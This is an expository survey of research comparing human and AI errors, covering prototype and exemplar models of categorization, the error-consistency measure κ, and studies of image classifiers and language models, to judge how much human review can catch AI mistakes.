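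### One exception and four judges

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose items vary on one feature, with members of category A at 1, 2, 3 and 9, and members of B at 7, 8, 10 and 11. The A member at 9 is the exception because it lies in the middle of the B members. The averages are 3.75 for A and 9 for B, so the exception exactly matches B's average.

The table gives the probability that each of four judges answers A. The last column is for a case at 9.2, which none of them has seen before.

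| Judge | Case at 2 | Case at 9 | New case at 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype model, $c=3$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prototype model, $c=0.5$ | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Exemplar model, $c=3$ | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Exemplar model, $c=0.5$ | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

At 2, all four judges answer A with high confidence, so someone who tested them only on cases like this would conclude that they work the same way. At 9, the prototype model answers B for any value of $c$.

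The exemplar model's answer depends on $c$. When $c$ is 3, the remembered case at 9 contributes a similarity of 1 to category A. The B's at 8 and 10 contribute 0.05 each, and those at 7 and 11 almost nothing, so the probability of A is 1/1.105, or about 0.905. When $c$ is 0.5, the judge still remembers the exception, but the four B's together contribute 1.95 and the A's only 1.10, so the probability of A drops to 0.36. The more probable category changes from A to B when $c$ falls below about 1.

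Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness that makes remembered cases seem more alike. A reviewer whose memory of individual cases has blurred may therefore give the same answers as one who never stored them.

Suppose the prototype model with $c=3$ stands for the AI model, and each judge gives its more probable answer for each of the eight known members. The AI model gets seven right and misses the exception. A person with sharp memory ($c=3$) gets all eight right, so the opportunity is one case in eight. A person with blurred memory ($c=0.5$) also misses only the exception, so the opportunity is zero.

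Remembering exceptions can also cause errors. If the new case at 9.2 is a B, like most cases in that region, the person with sharp memory is the one who gets it wrong, because the case looks so much like the exception.

Judges can also disagree because they attend to different features. The exception is 5.25 units from A's average on the first feature. If a second feature is 0 for every member of A, including the exception, and 5 for every member of B, the exception is 5 units from B's average on that feature. The prototype model then classifies the exception correctly once the second feature gets more than about 51% of the weight, without storing any individual case. Whales, for example, are shaped like fish, but anyone who attends to how they breathe will group them with mammals.

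Two judges who agree on every typical case may still disagree on atypical ones. They could differ in what they store, how finely they discriminate or which features they use, and a single disagreement isn't enough to tell which difference is responsible.

### Half a million judgements of photographs

Most of the evidence for exemplar models comes from simple shapes with a few features that the experimenters chose. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, tested prototype and exemplar models on photographs instead. They used 10,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard computer vision dataset, with 1,000 in each of ten categories, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Online, 2,570 people each sorted 200 pictures as quickly and accurately as they could, giving 511,400 judgements, about 50 for each picture.

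An earlier version of the paper, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), reported that people's average accuracy was 95%. Nearly everyone agreed on most pictures, but accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 9% to 100%. Extra reviewers would probably not have helped on the pictures with the lowest accuracy, because most people got them wrong. People most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and cars with trucks.

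To apply either formula to a photograph, one must first turn it into a list of numbers, its *representation*. Battleday and colleagues tried five kinds. The first two were the raw pixels and a hand-designed description of local edges. The third came from BiGAN, a neural network trained on pictures without category labels. The last two came from the final layers of networks trained to name the objects in pictures: the older AlexNet, which was right on 82% of these pictures, and DenseNet, which was right on 93%.

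For each representation, they fitted three prototype models and two exemplar models to people's choices, and reported the better of the two exemplar models. The simplest prototype model used plain distance to the category average. The second could weight some features more than others, and the third could use different weights for each category. They fitted the models by cross-validation, testing each on pictures held out from the fitting. They also checked that the more flexible models did not perform better merely because they had more adjustable parameters.

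The choice of representation affected the fit far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. The models predicted human choices well with features from AlexNet or DenseNet and poorly with the other three representations. Both AlexNet and DenseNet had learned from labels. The number of features did not explain the difference in fit, since DenseNet and the edge description had roughly the same number. Network design did not explain it either, because BiGAN uses the same kind of layers as AlexNet and did considerably worse.

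It makes sense that the representation matters so much, because both formulas start from distances. If a deer on grass lies closer to a horse on grass than to a deer in snow, neither averaging the deer nor storing each one will separate the animals reliably. Zhang and colleagues note that a network trained without labels might learn to separate blue backgrounds from green ones instead of deer from horses. Either rule will work if the representation already puts the deer together.

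Prototype and exemplar models fit about equally well, as long as the prototype model could adjust its weights. This was surprising because decades of laboratory work had favoured exemplar models. The 2019 version had reported that prototype models did better, but the published paper calls the two comparable. In simulations, Battleday and colleagues found that exemplar models do better when categories are complicated, features are few and examples are plentiful, as in many laboratory studies. With many features, a simple boundary between two category averages can do just as well.

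There are two reasons to be careful about this tie. First, AlexNet and DenseNet had learned features that let a simple boundary separate the categories, which favours prototypes, although the tie also held for raw pixels and the edge description. Second, nobody knows which cats and trucks the participants had seen in their lives, so the exemplar model used the pictures in the collection in place of their memories. A better record of those memories might have favoured the exemplar model.

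On pictures that people disagreed about, which are more relevant to review, the best psychological models matched human choices more closely than DenseNet's own output probabilities did, even though these models used features from the same network. They were also better at predicting people's second most common answer. When most people gave the same answer, DenseNet's probabilities matched human choices about as well as the psychological models did.

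The network's features thus contained information about people's uncertainty that its answers reflected less well. This suggests that people and the network differ most on ambiguous pictures, though it doesn't show which of them was right.

### People use both kinds of memory

Perhaps neither family of models is better overall. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) scanned the brains of 29 people as they learned two invented species of cartoon animal. The animals varied on eight features, and every animal shown during training differed from its species' prototype on two of them. Between rounds of training, participants classified both these animals and new ones.

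Accuracy fell steadily as the animals became less like the prototype, which fits the prototype model. But participants were also more accurate on animals they had studied (83%) than on new ones equally far from the prototype (77%). A judge who stored only averages would not show this difference.

The brain scans showed a similar pattern. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked each animal's similarity to the prototypes, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex tracked its similarity to the remembered animals. By the final test, Bowman and colleagues could no longer detect these exemplar signals, the advantage for studied animals was no longer statistically significant, and the prototype model was the better fit for about two thirds of the participants.

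Bowman and colleagues designed the task to encourage both kinds of memory, so the results show that people can use the two together but do not measure how often they do. The separation between brain areas was also not entirely clean, because in the two prototype areas the prototype signal was not significantly stronger than the exemplar signal during learning.

Other experiments have found the opposite change over time. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, suspected that exemplar models had succeeded partly because experimenters tended to use small, poorly differentiated categories and to look only at the end of learning. They followed learners from the start and found that the prototype model had a strong advantage early on, but the exemplar model fitted better by the end.

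Devraj and colleagues found this late shift puzzling, because memories of individual cases fade faster than general knowledge. They suspected that the experiments' schedule was responsible. Most such studies repeat every item equally often throughout, whereas outside the laboratory, the longer something has been absent, the less likely it is to return. Words in newspaper headlines, for example, follow this pattern.

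To test this, they had people sort 14 nonsense words, such as *gafuzi* and *gyfuzi*, into two categories over 616 trials. Each category had one exception, a word that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. Sixty people saw every word equally often throughout. Another sixty saw each word often when it was new and then less and less often.

In the first group, accuracy rose from 62% to 73%, and the exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew. In the second group, accuracy on a word was 92% soon after it was introduced but fell to 81% by the end, and the exemplar model's advantage shrank. The number of words people had seen so far also affected how well the exemplar model fitted, but the pattern held when Devraj and colleagues looked only at periods when that number was constant.

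A second experiment varied the number of exceptions, and the exemplar model's advantage grew as exceptions increased. Without exceptions, the two models fitted the data about equally well, probably because they predicted nearly the same answers. People seem to rely more on individual cases when averages would mislead them, provided those cases come up often enough to stay in memory.

So a reviewer's experience of a rare failure is less useful if the failure happened long ago and has not come up since, because the reviewer may now judge a similar case by what such cases are usually like.

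### When human and model errors should diverge

Psychologists built these theories to explain which category people choose, not to predict the value of human review. None of the experiments above counted how often people and an AI model were wrong on the same cases. A modern AI model does not necessarily store averages or individual cases in the form these theories assume, and many review tasks, such as checking a long proof, involve much more than sorting cases into categories. The theories still suggest some hypotheses, which researchers can test by filling in the four-cell table separately for different kinds of cases.

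On typical cases, the person and the AI model should both usually be right, leaving little for a reviewer to correct. Errors should become more common as cases become less typical, including errors they both make. If both rely on similar averages, both will put an exception in the category it resembles. On a task with several possible answers, they should tend to choose the same wrong one. To test this, researchers would need typicality ratings from people who are not among the reviewers, and an answer key that does not rest on popular opinion.

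Human review should add the most value on exceptions that the reviewer has seen often or recently and that the AI model has not learned. Rarity alone is not enough, because a neural network may have memorised some rare examples from its training data. A penguin differs greatly from the average bird, but a zookeeper sees penguins every day. An exemplar model therefore predicts that the zookeeper's advantage depends on the penguins they have seen, not on how unusual penguins are. To test this, one could teach a random half of the reviewers a set of exceptions and then give all the reviewers new cases that resemble them. The trained half should correct more of the AI model's errors at first, and the benefit should fade if such cases do not recur.

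The results on photographs suggest that two judges' errors will differ more when they use different features than when they use the same features differently. This would be fairly easy to check by classifying the same pictures twice with one network's features, once by the nearest average and once by the nearest remembered examples, and then repeating the test with a network trained on different data. If the features matter more, switching networks should change the overlap with human errors more than switching classification rules does. A human reviewer who notices something the AI model ignores would then add more than one who looks at the same things but reasons about them differently.

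Finally, a person who remembers exceptions should sometimes see exceptions where there are none. In the worked example, the person with sharp memory corrected the AI model at 9 but misjudged the new case at 9.2. A reviewer who has learned to spot one unusual kind of deception may also flag honest reports that resemble it. If so, a rule that sends every unusual case to a person will improve accuracy on known exceptions but reduce it on ordinary cases that resemble them.

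## Whether people and image classifiers fail on the same pictures

Photographs are convenient for testing these ideas because a person and a neural network can classify the same picture using the same list of categories, and the correct answer is usually beyond dispute.

### Error consistency

Most of these studies measure the overlap in errors with *error consistency*, κ, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from Cohen's κ, an older measure of agreement between raters. It starts from the share of pictures on which the two judges match, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Call this share $c_{\text{obs}}$. Independent judges with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ would match on a share

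$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

and κ is the excess over this, as a fraction of the largest excess there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person and a model classify 100 pictures, with these results.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 62 | 8 |
| **Person wrong** | 18 | 12 |

The person and the model are both right on 62 of the 100 pictures and both wrong on 12, so they match on 74. The person is right on 70% and the model on 80%, so if their errors were independent, they would match on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. That makes κ equal to (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.32.

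A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap only as much as chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means that both judges fail on exactly the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ for two equally accurate judges can also be read as a rate of copying. If one judge sometimes copies the other's result, right or wrong, and otherwise answers independently, κ is the share of cases copied. With equal accuracies, κ also equals φ, so the earlier formula for the share of the model's errors that the person gets right still applies. If both are right 75% of the time and κ is 0.3, the person could correct about 53% of the model's errors, compared with 75% if the errors were independent.

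How often the judges match mostly measures how accurate they are, though it would be simpler to report. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) points out that two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time match on 90.5% of pictures. Nearly all of those matches are pictures that both got right, so they give no information about the judges' errors.

High accuracy also makes κ less reliable. On 100 pictures, those two judges make five errors each. If they share one error, κ is 0.16, and if they share two, it is 0.37, so a single picture can change the conclusion. If one judge makes no errors, κ is 0 however many the other makes. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. They recommend using at least 1,000 pictures, chosen so that accuracy is around 75%.

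Unequal accuracies limit κ, just as they limit φ. In the first section's example of shared errors, where the person had no corrections to offer, κ is only 0.74.

### People resembled people, and networks resembled networks

On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare. Geirhos and colleagues therefore relied mainly on altered pictures that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. These included line drawings, black silhouettes and "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same pictures to 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet and to CORnet-S, a network designed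 to imitate the visual system of primates.

On the 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people. It was 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network, and no higher between a person and CORnet-S. κ between the two networks was 0.71. If every judge were right 75% of the time, these values would mean that a second person would be right on about half of the first person's errors, while a person would be right on about 70% of ResNet-50's.

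That supposition makes the comparison look better than it should, because the networks were less accurate than the people. On silhouettes, for example, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, and κ cannot exceed 0.56 for two judges with those accuracies. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that this mismatch explains at least part of the low consistency between people and networks. Cue-conflict pictures also have two defensible answers, one based on shape and one on texture, so a network that goes by texture is almost bound to disagree with people who go by shape.

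Klein and colleagues put confidence intervals on the results of a larger follow-up experiment by Geirhos's group, which tested 52 networks on 17 kinds of distortion. People were still more consistent with one another than the networks were with people. But the intervals of networks next to each other in the ranking all overlapped, so it was unclear from the data which networks were most like people.

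### Ordinary photographs

Errors can be compared on undistorted pictures if the judges make enough of them. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, used 10,000 undistorted pictures from CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in the study by Battleday and colleagues. Each picture had three crowd-sourced labels, which were right about 82% of the time. Thirteen networks, trained on similarly imperfect labels for other pictures, were right 84.5% to 90% of the time.

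Liu and colleagues compared which wrong category each person or network chose, which κ does not measure. The choice matters for review because two judges who are both wrong will still visibly disagree, which warns of an error, unless they chose the same category. The networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they had learned from different people's labels or had different designs. People shared fewer of their mistakes, and a person and a network shared fewer still.

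We can also calculate κ from their figures. One network was right on 85.0% of pictures, one set of human labels was right on 81.9%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.8%. Both were therefore wrong on 4.2%, not far above the 2.7% expected by chance, which gives a κ of about 0.1. The human labels were right on 72% of the pictures the network got wrong. Between that network and one of the more accurate networks, κ is about 0.56.

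Liu and colleagues then sorted the pictures by difficulty. When they sorted by the networks' confidence, the networks' accuracy rose with it, but people's accuracy rose only slightly. People were more accurate than the networks on the pictures where the networks had little confidence. When the researchers sorted by how long people took or how much they disagreed, both people and networks did worse on the harder pictures.

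Part of this asymmetry may come from carelessness. The participants in Battleday and colleagues' experiment averaged 95% accuracy on pictures from the same collection, so many of the errors in these labels were probably slips, which can happen on any picture. Slips make people's errors look less like the network's without giving people any special insight. A more careful reviewer would probably correct more than 72% of the network's errors, but a larger proportion of that reviewer's remaining errors would probably be shared with the network, because most would be on ambiguous pictures.

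### Pictures that people find atypical

In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks make more errors on atypical cases, as predicted in the previous section. From 117,000 everyday photographs in 23 categories, such as muffin, canoe and firefighter, they selected 10,000 that an automatic method ranked as likely to be unusual. They and a group of crowd workers then compared each one with other pictures of the same category. They judged 1,925 to be atypical, most often because the object appeared in an unusual setting.

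Three networks were all less accurate on the atypical pictures than on the typical ones. DenseNet121 was right on 64% of the typical pictures and 43% of the atypical ones, and VGG19's accuracy fell from 56% to 23%. In this broad sense, the same pictures are difficult for people and networks.

People and image classifiers often disagreed on individual pictures. DenseNet121 labelled a bird on a beach as a firefighter, probably because of a red boat in the picture, although people considered it a typical picture of a bird. It also correctly labelled a firefighting scene that people found odd because the picture showed only a small helicopter and smoke. The network had apparently learned to associate smoke with firefighters. A similar association between water and canoes led it to label a surfer as a canoe.

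A reviewer who checked only the pictures that looked unusual to them would miss errors like the one on the beach. But the study doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would correct, because it recorded whether people found a picture atypical, not whether they could name what was in it without help. The definition of atypical also included pictures whose setting resembles that of another category, and a network that relies on the setting will fail on exactly those pictures.

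### Unusual poses and the value of time

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured human accuracy on atypical views in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They made 147 images of 51 objects, such as a violin and a stretcher, either upright or rotated into odd positions, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each. Twelve people first saw the images for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed each image to interrupt further visual processing. Everyone then saw the same images again without a time limit. Five image-recognition networks did the same task.

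| Judge | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |

On upright objects, a reviewer would have had almost nothing to correct. On unusual poses, a person with enough time would have corrected nearly all of the networks' errors. That is at least 32 images in every 100, because people's accuracy was 32 percentage points higher than the networks'. People needed only about two seconds per image, but with 40 milliseconds they were hardly better than the networks.

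This is the clearest case of atypical inputs creating room for human review, with two qualifications. First, the researchers had chosen almost half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, people were still nearly perfect, but the best of the five networks reached 82%. Second, the room for review was already disappearing with some models that handle both images and text. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, was right on 97.7% of the unusual poses, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected only about two cases in 100.

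When people saw each image for 40 milliseconds, they and the five networks had similar accuracies but made different errors. The networks averaged 80% accuracy on poses that EfficientNet had got right and 54% on those it had got wrong, while people did about equally well on both. All five networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised its overall structure. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could do so from the surface pattern.

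However, the difference in errors may be smaller than it looks, because a person who doesn't recognise an object will still pick the right name half the time. If people either recognised an object or guessed, an accuracy of 69.8% means that they recognised about 40% of the objects and guessed the rest. Lucky guesses count towards the opportunity in the four-cell table, even though a reviewer who is guessing adds no information. Such guesses also lower κ, which was already imprecise because there were fewer than 100 rotated images.

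### Distortions that no model has seen

By 2025, networks had trained on so many web images that blur and noise were familiar to them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six new distortions. One rebuilds a picture from tiny unrelated photographs, and another covers it with geometric shapes. Each comes in five strengths, from one that barely affects recognition to one that makes it nearly impossible. In a laboratory, 19 people classified 11,400 of these pictures into 16 categories, viewing each for up to 2.5 seconds. The researchers also tested 58 models on the same kinds of pictures.

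People were right 47% of the time on average, and the best person was right 55% of the time. The best model reached 67.5%. On pictures covered with shapes, it got 81% right and the best person got 40%, probably because the model could use scraps of background. On the mosaics and on pictures with strips shifted sideways, the best person did about as well as the best model or slightly better.

The error consistency (κ) between people and models ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 according to the caption of the paper's chart, though the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that people and models still make quite different mistakes. But because the models were often more accurate than people, there is less for a reviewer to correct than these values might suggest. If an average person is right on 47% of images and a model on 67.5%, a κ of 0.15 means the person is right on 35% of the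 model's errors, and a κ of 0.45 means only 12%. In both cases, a reviewer could overturn many more correct answers than they could fix wrong ones.

Some of that overlap may exist only because Li and colleagues mixed easy and hard pictures, comparing each model with a single list of human answers that covered all strengths of distortion.

Distorted pictures have advantages for research. They produce enough errors to count, and the correct answer comes from the undistorted original rather than from what most people think they see. They can also isolate the cues a person or model relies on, such as shape or texture. But the experimenter decides how strong the distortions are and how long people may look, and these choices largely determine how much human review could add. A radiologist checking scans or a moderator checking photographs has more than a fifth of a second to look, can usually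 zoom in, and may know where the picture came from. The cases they find difficult also don't look much like mosaics. The experiments are therefore better evidence that human and model errors *can* differ than of how often they differ in a particular job.

### Have more accurate models become more human-like?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that, among the networks they tested, those with better ImageNet scores made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict pictures. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the better networks' errors were less consistent with people's.

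Such a decline is harder to interpret than it seems. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that as a model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures approaches 100%, its κ with people must approach 0. Suppose a person is right on 75% of pictures and a model on 99%, and the person is also wrong on every picture the model gets wrong. The person can't correct any of the model's errors, but κ is only 0.06, which looks like near-independence. To know whether a reviewer could still correct a better model, we need the share of its errors that people get right, not just κ.

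Athreya and Malladi later tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes and compared their answers with those of the original ten observers. The models ranged from older networks to systems that take both images and text, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The observers averaged 72% accuracy, and 34 of the models did better. Only four models were as consistent with people as people were with one another (average κ of 0.49). All four were large commercial models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent with people. The other 30 models that beat human accuracy typically reached about 78% of the human level of consistency.

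Accurate models can make quite human-like errors, but many do not. With only 80 pictures, the ranking of individual models is uncertain. Silhouettes were also the only kind of altered picture on which better networks had already become more human-like in 2020, so the result may not extend to other kinds.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *HumanVQA*. They collected 960 questions about images from ten existing tests, such as which of two captions fits a picture, and gave them to 20 models and, in the main experiment, to 120 people. Most of the pictures were undistorted, and each question had two possible answers. People were right 67% of the time when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and had no time limit. Thirteen of the models were more accurate than people who saw the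 picture briefly, but only six were more accurate than people with no time limit.

The overlap between model and human errors also depended on how long people viewed the picture. Older models that process the picture and the text separately made errors most like those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, though the similarity was not much greater than their accuracy would predict. Models that process the picture and the question together, as current chatbots do, made errors more like those of people who took their time. This similarity went beyond what accuracy would predict and was clearest among the more accurate models. It could limit the value of human review, because reviewers should ideally take their time.

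People and models still each got some questions right that the other got wrong. Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most unhurried people got wrong. For the eleven strongest models that process picture and question together, about three quarters of these questions came from three tests that often depend on small details in large pictures. People saw each picture at a fixed size and could not zoom in. They scored 61% on one of these tests, whereas its creators had reported 99% for people under other conditions. A reviewer with a better view might therefore have made far fewer of these errors.

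The strong models' errors were scattered over many questions. Of the 518 questions that unhurried people answered correctly, only two were missed by at least nine of the eleven models. When one of these models failed on a question that people found manageable, several of the others had usually answered it correctly, so either a person or another model could have corrected the error.

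## Whether people and language models fail on the same questions

An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, while a language model answers questions on almost any subject, often in its own words. Its errors can therefore differ from people's in several ways. People and models may find different topics hard, fail on different questions within a topic, or give different wrong answers to the same question. These differences are worth separating because they matter for different arrangements of review.

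### Hard topics

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for questions that are easy for people but not for models. They wrote 315 short questions, some about pictures, and kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80% of their answers were right.

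People did worst on mathematics, where models did best. People answered 76% of the mathematical questions correctly, 77% of the reasoning questions and 84% of the questions that test vision. Eighteen models averaged 98% on mathematics and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

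Only the order of the topics can be compared here, because the human and model figures cover different sets of questions. The human figures cover all 315. The model figures cover the 136 that remained after the researchers removed faulty questions and any that fewer than three of the four people got right. This removal does not explain the reversal, because the five models that the researchers used while writing the questions showed the same order on all 315. But the reversal may be partly due to the researchers looking for questions that models fail. Models rarely fail simple questions about text or numbers, so someone who wants a model to fail has to write a fiddly question, and people make mistakes on those too. For example, three of the four people who had to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one. In contrast, models can fail questions about pictures that people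 find easy. The reversal might therefore be weaker in a random sample of everyday questions.

A topic can also be hard for a model because of its training data. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app that records how many players answer each one correctly. One question asks for the portable lighting device, common on camping trips, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". The answer is a lantern, which 67% of players got right, but OpenAI's GPT-4o often answered "torch", a word from the question itself.

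GPT-4o was wrong on 3.4% of questions whose answer has its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% of those whose answer doesn't. Human error rates were similar for the two groups, at 58.1% and 59.5%. The players could buzz in before the question had finished, so their low accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reviewer with the whole question would do. But the comparison shows that a gap in the training material can make a model err several times as often on questions that are no harder for people.

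Other work has found that people and models struggle with much the same kinds of question. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with a missing word and two options for filling it in. In one scene, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. People and models often get this wrong, but both do well when the soup is on the stove. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when the same scene came up again, so inattention does not explain the human errors.

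Across 11 categories of scenes, each with two ways of posing the problem, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the performance of Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model. This was the closest match among the 46 models. Gemma was right only 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right on 90% and 87% of the scenes, and their results resembled people's less.

Differences between topics matter most for routing, because a rule can usually identify a question's topic before anyone knows whether the answer is right. The Wikipedia pattern would be harder to use because it depends on the correct answer. A rule should send a topic to people only if they are more accurate on it than the model, and people can do best on vision without beating the model on any topic. On the 136 questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, partly because people had done well on them, a single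 person was right 90.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model they tested, was right 97.8% of the time on those questions and three close variants of each.

### Hard questions within a topic

Two judges can be equally good at a topic and still fail on different questions in it. The four-cell table counts this difference, and any scheme that combines independent answers depends on it. Approval depends on it too, because a reviewer corrects particular answers rather than whole topics.

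On school and professional exams, the overlap looks small. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 21 models with difficulty ratings from human test-takers. The rank correlation between question difficulty for models and for people was only 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam, about 0.3 on two tests of reading and language, and 0.39 on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission test.

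Nearly all of this difference favors the models, which makes it less promising for human review than it may seem. Among the third of questions that people found hardest, the share that over 90% of the models solved ranged from 22% to 70%, depending on the exam. Among the easiest third, the share that most models failed was never above 1.3%. So a typical model could have corrected a typical student on many questions, but the student could have corrected the model on very few. A single model may still fail on easy questions that most of the others get right.

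Kelly and colleagues also found no sign that questions harder for people were harder for models. Models were right on 89% of the questions that all four people solved and on 93% of those that only three solved. But the researchers had already removed the questions that most people failed, so the remaining ones varied little in how hard they were for people. Similarly, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that low agreement between human markers on a short-answer exam question did not reliably predict that models would mark it badly.

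Dutch word puzzles show more overlap. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) collects puzzles in which three clues point to one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession lead to *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles, and 54% of their answers were right.

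Models are generally more accurate on puzzles that more people solved. Gemma 3 27B, the best of the openly available models, solved 21% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved and 56% of those that all three solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, solved 72.5% and 95.3%. Van Noord and Voors looked through the 43 puzzles that nobody solved and found no single reason for Sol's success on them.

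Their figures are detailed enough to fill in the four-cell table, in percentages, for each model paired with one of the three people, chosen at random for each puzzle.

| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 39.3 | 56.3 | 88.8 |
| Only the person right (opportunity) | 28.2 | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| Only the model right (risk) | 13.5 | 19.5 | 38.0 |
| Both wrong (joint error) | 32.5 | 26.5 | 8.0 |
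| Model errors on which the person is right | 46 | 39 | 29 |

If the errors were independent, the person would be right on 54% of each model's errors. The actual share is lower for all three models and lowest for Sol. About half of Sol's remaining errors fall on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, so even a reviewer who consulted all three people and always picked the right answer could have corrected only the other half.

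Part of the overlap probably comes from rare words, since both people and models did better when the answer was a common one.

The table's 38% risk for Sol, however, overstates the harm human review would do. Van Noord and Voors examined 79 puzzles on which the more accurate of their two full-test participants had not given the expected answer, and 47 of the answers were blank. A reviewer who has no answer of their own has little reason to overrule the model.

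### Strong models and weak models

How closely a model's difficulties match people's depends on how good the model is. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models on seven kinds of confusing sentence, each paired with a plainer version of the same sentence. One confusing sentence was "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", and the question was whom the student liked. Its plainer version was "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". People read the sentences one word at a time, had five seconds to answer, and were right on only 28% of the confusing ones.

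People do better on the plainer versions. Most models did too, except those so weak that they failed on both versions or so strong that they succeeded on both. Amouyal and colleagues call the range in between the "sweet spot". On their sentences with two similar nouns, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", the two smallest Qwen models were too weak to show the human pattern, the two middle-sized ones showed it, and the two largest were too strong.

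Whether a model makes errors where people do also depends on the kind of sentence. With little reasoning, GPT-5 was right on 94% of the sentences that strain a reader's memory or contain several negations, but on only 47% of "garden-path" sentences, which invite a wrong first reading. More reasoning raised the latter figure to 88.5%. A model can thus do well on one kind of sentence that people find hard and still do badly on another, and a change of settings may be enough to remove the remaining difficulty.

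This is a loose test of similarity, since a model only has to do worse on the confusing sentences than on the plain ones to pass. The answer key is also doubtful in places. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", people had to say whether the man hunted the deer, and the official answer is no. People gave the official answer 13% of the time on sentences of this type, and only 19% of the time on plainer versions such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". Most readers evidently assume that he was hunting the deer. A model that assumes the same is counted as sharing a human error, though the assumption may be a sensible one.

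Models on either side of the sweet spot are not ideal for a reviewer. A weak model makes many errors that a person can correct, but few people would choose to rely on it. A model too strong to share people's difficulties with a kind of sentence leaves them almost nothing to correct.

### Wrong answers to the same question

As with the photographs, when the person and the model are both wrong but give different answers, their disagreement still warns of an error. Whether their wrong answers match therefore matters when people combine independent answers. It also matters for approval, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to object to it. It doesn't matter for routing, which uses only one judge's answer. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match because only one wrong answer is possible.

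On four-option questions, models tend to choose the same wrong answers as students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested older open models on 3,202 exam questions. When a model chose a wrong letter, it matched the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, while random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option separately, the range was only 39% to 44%.

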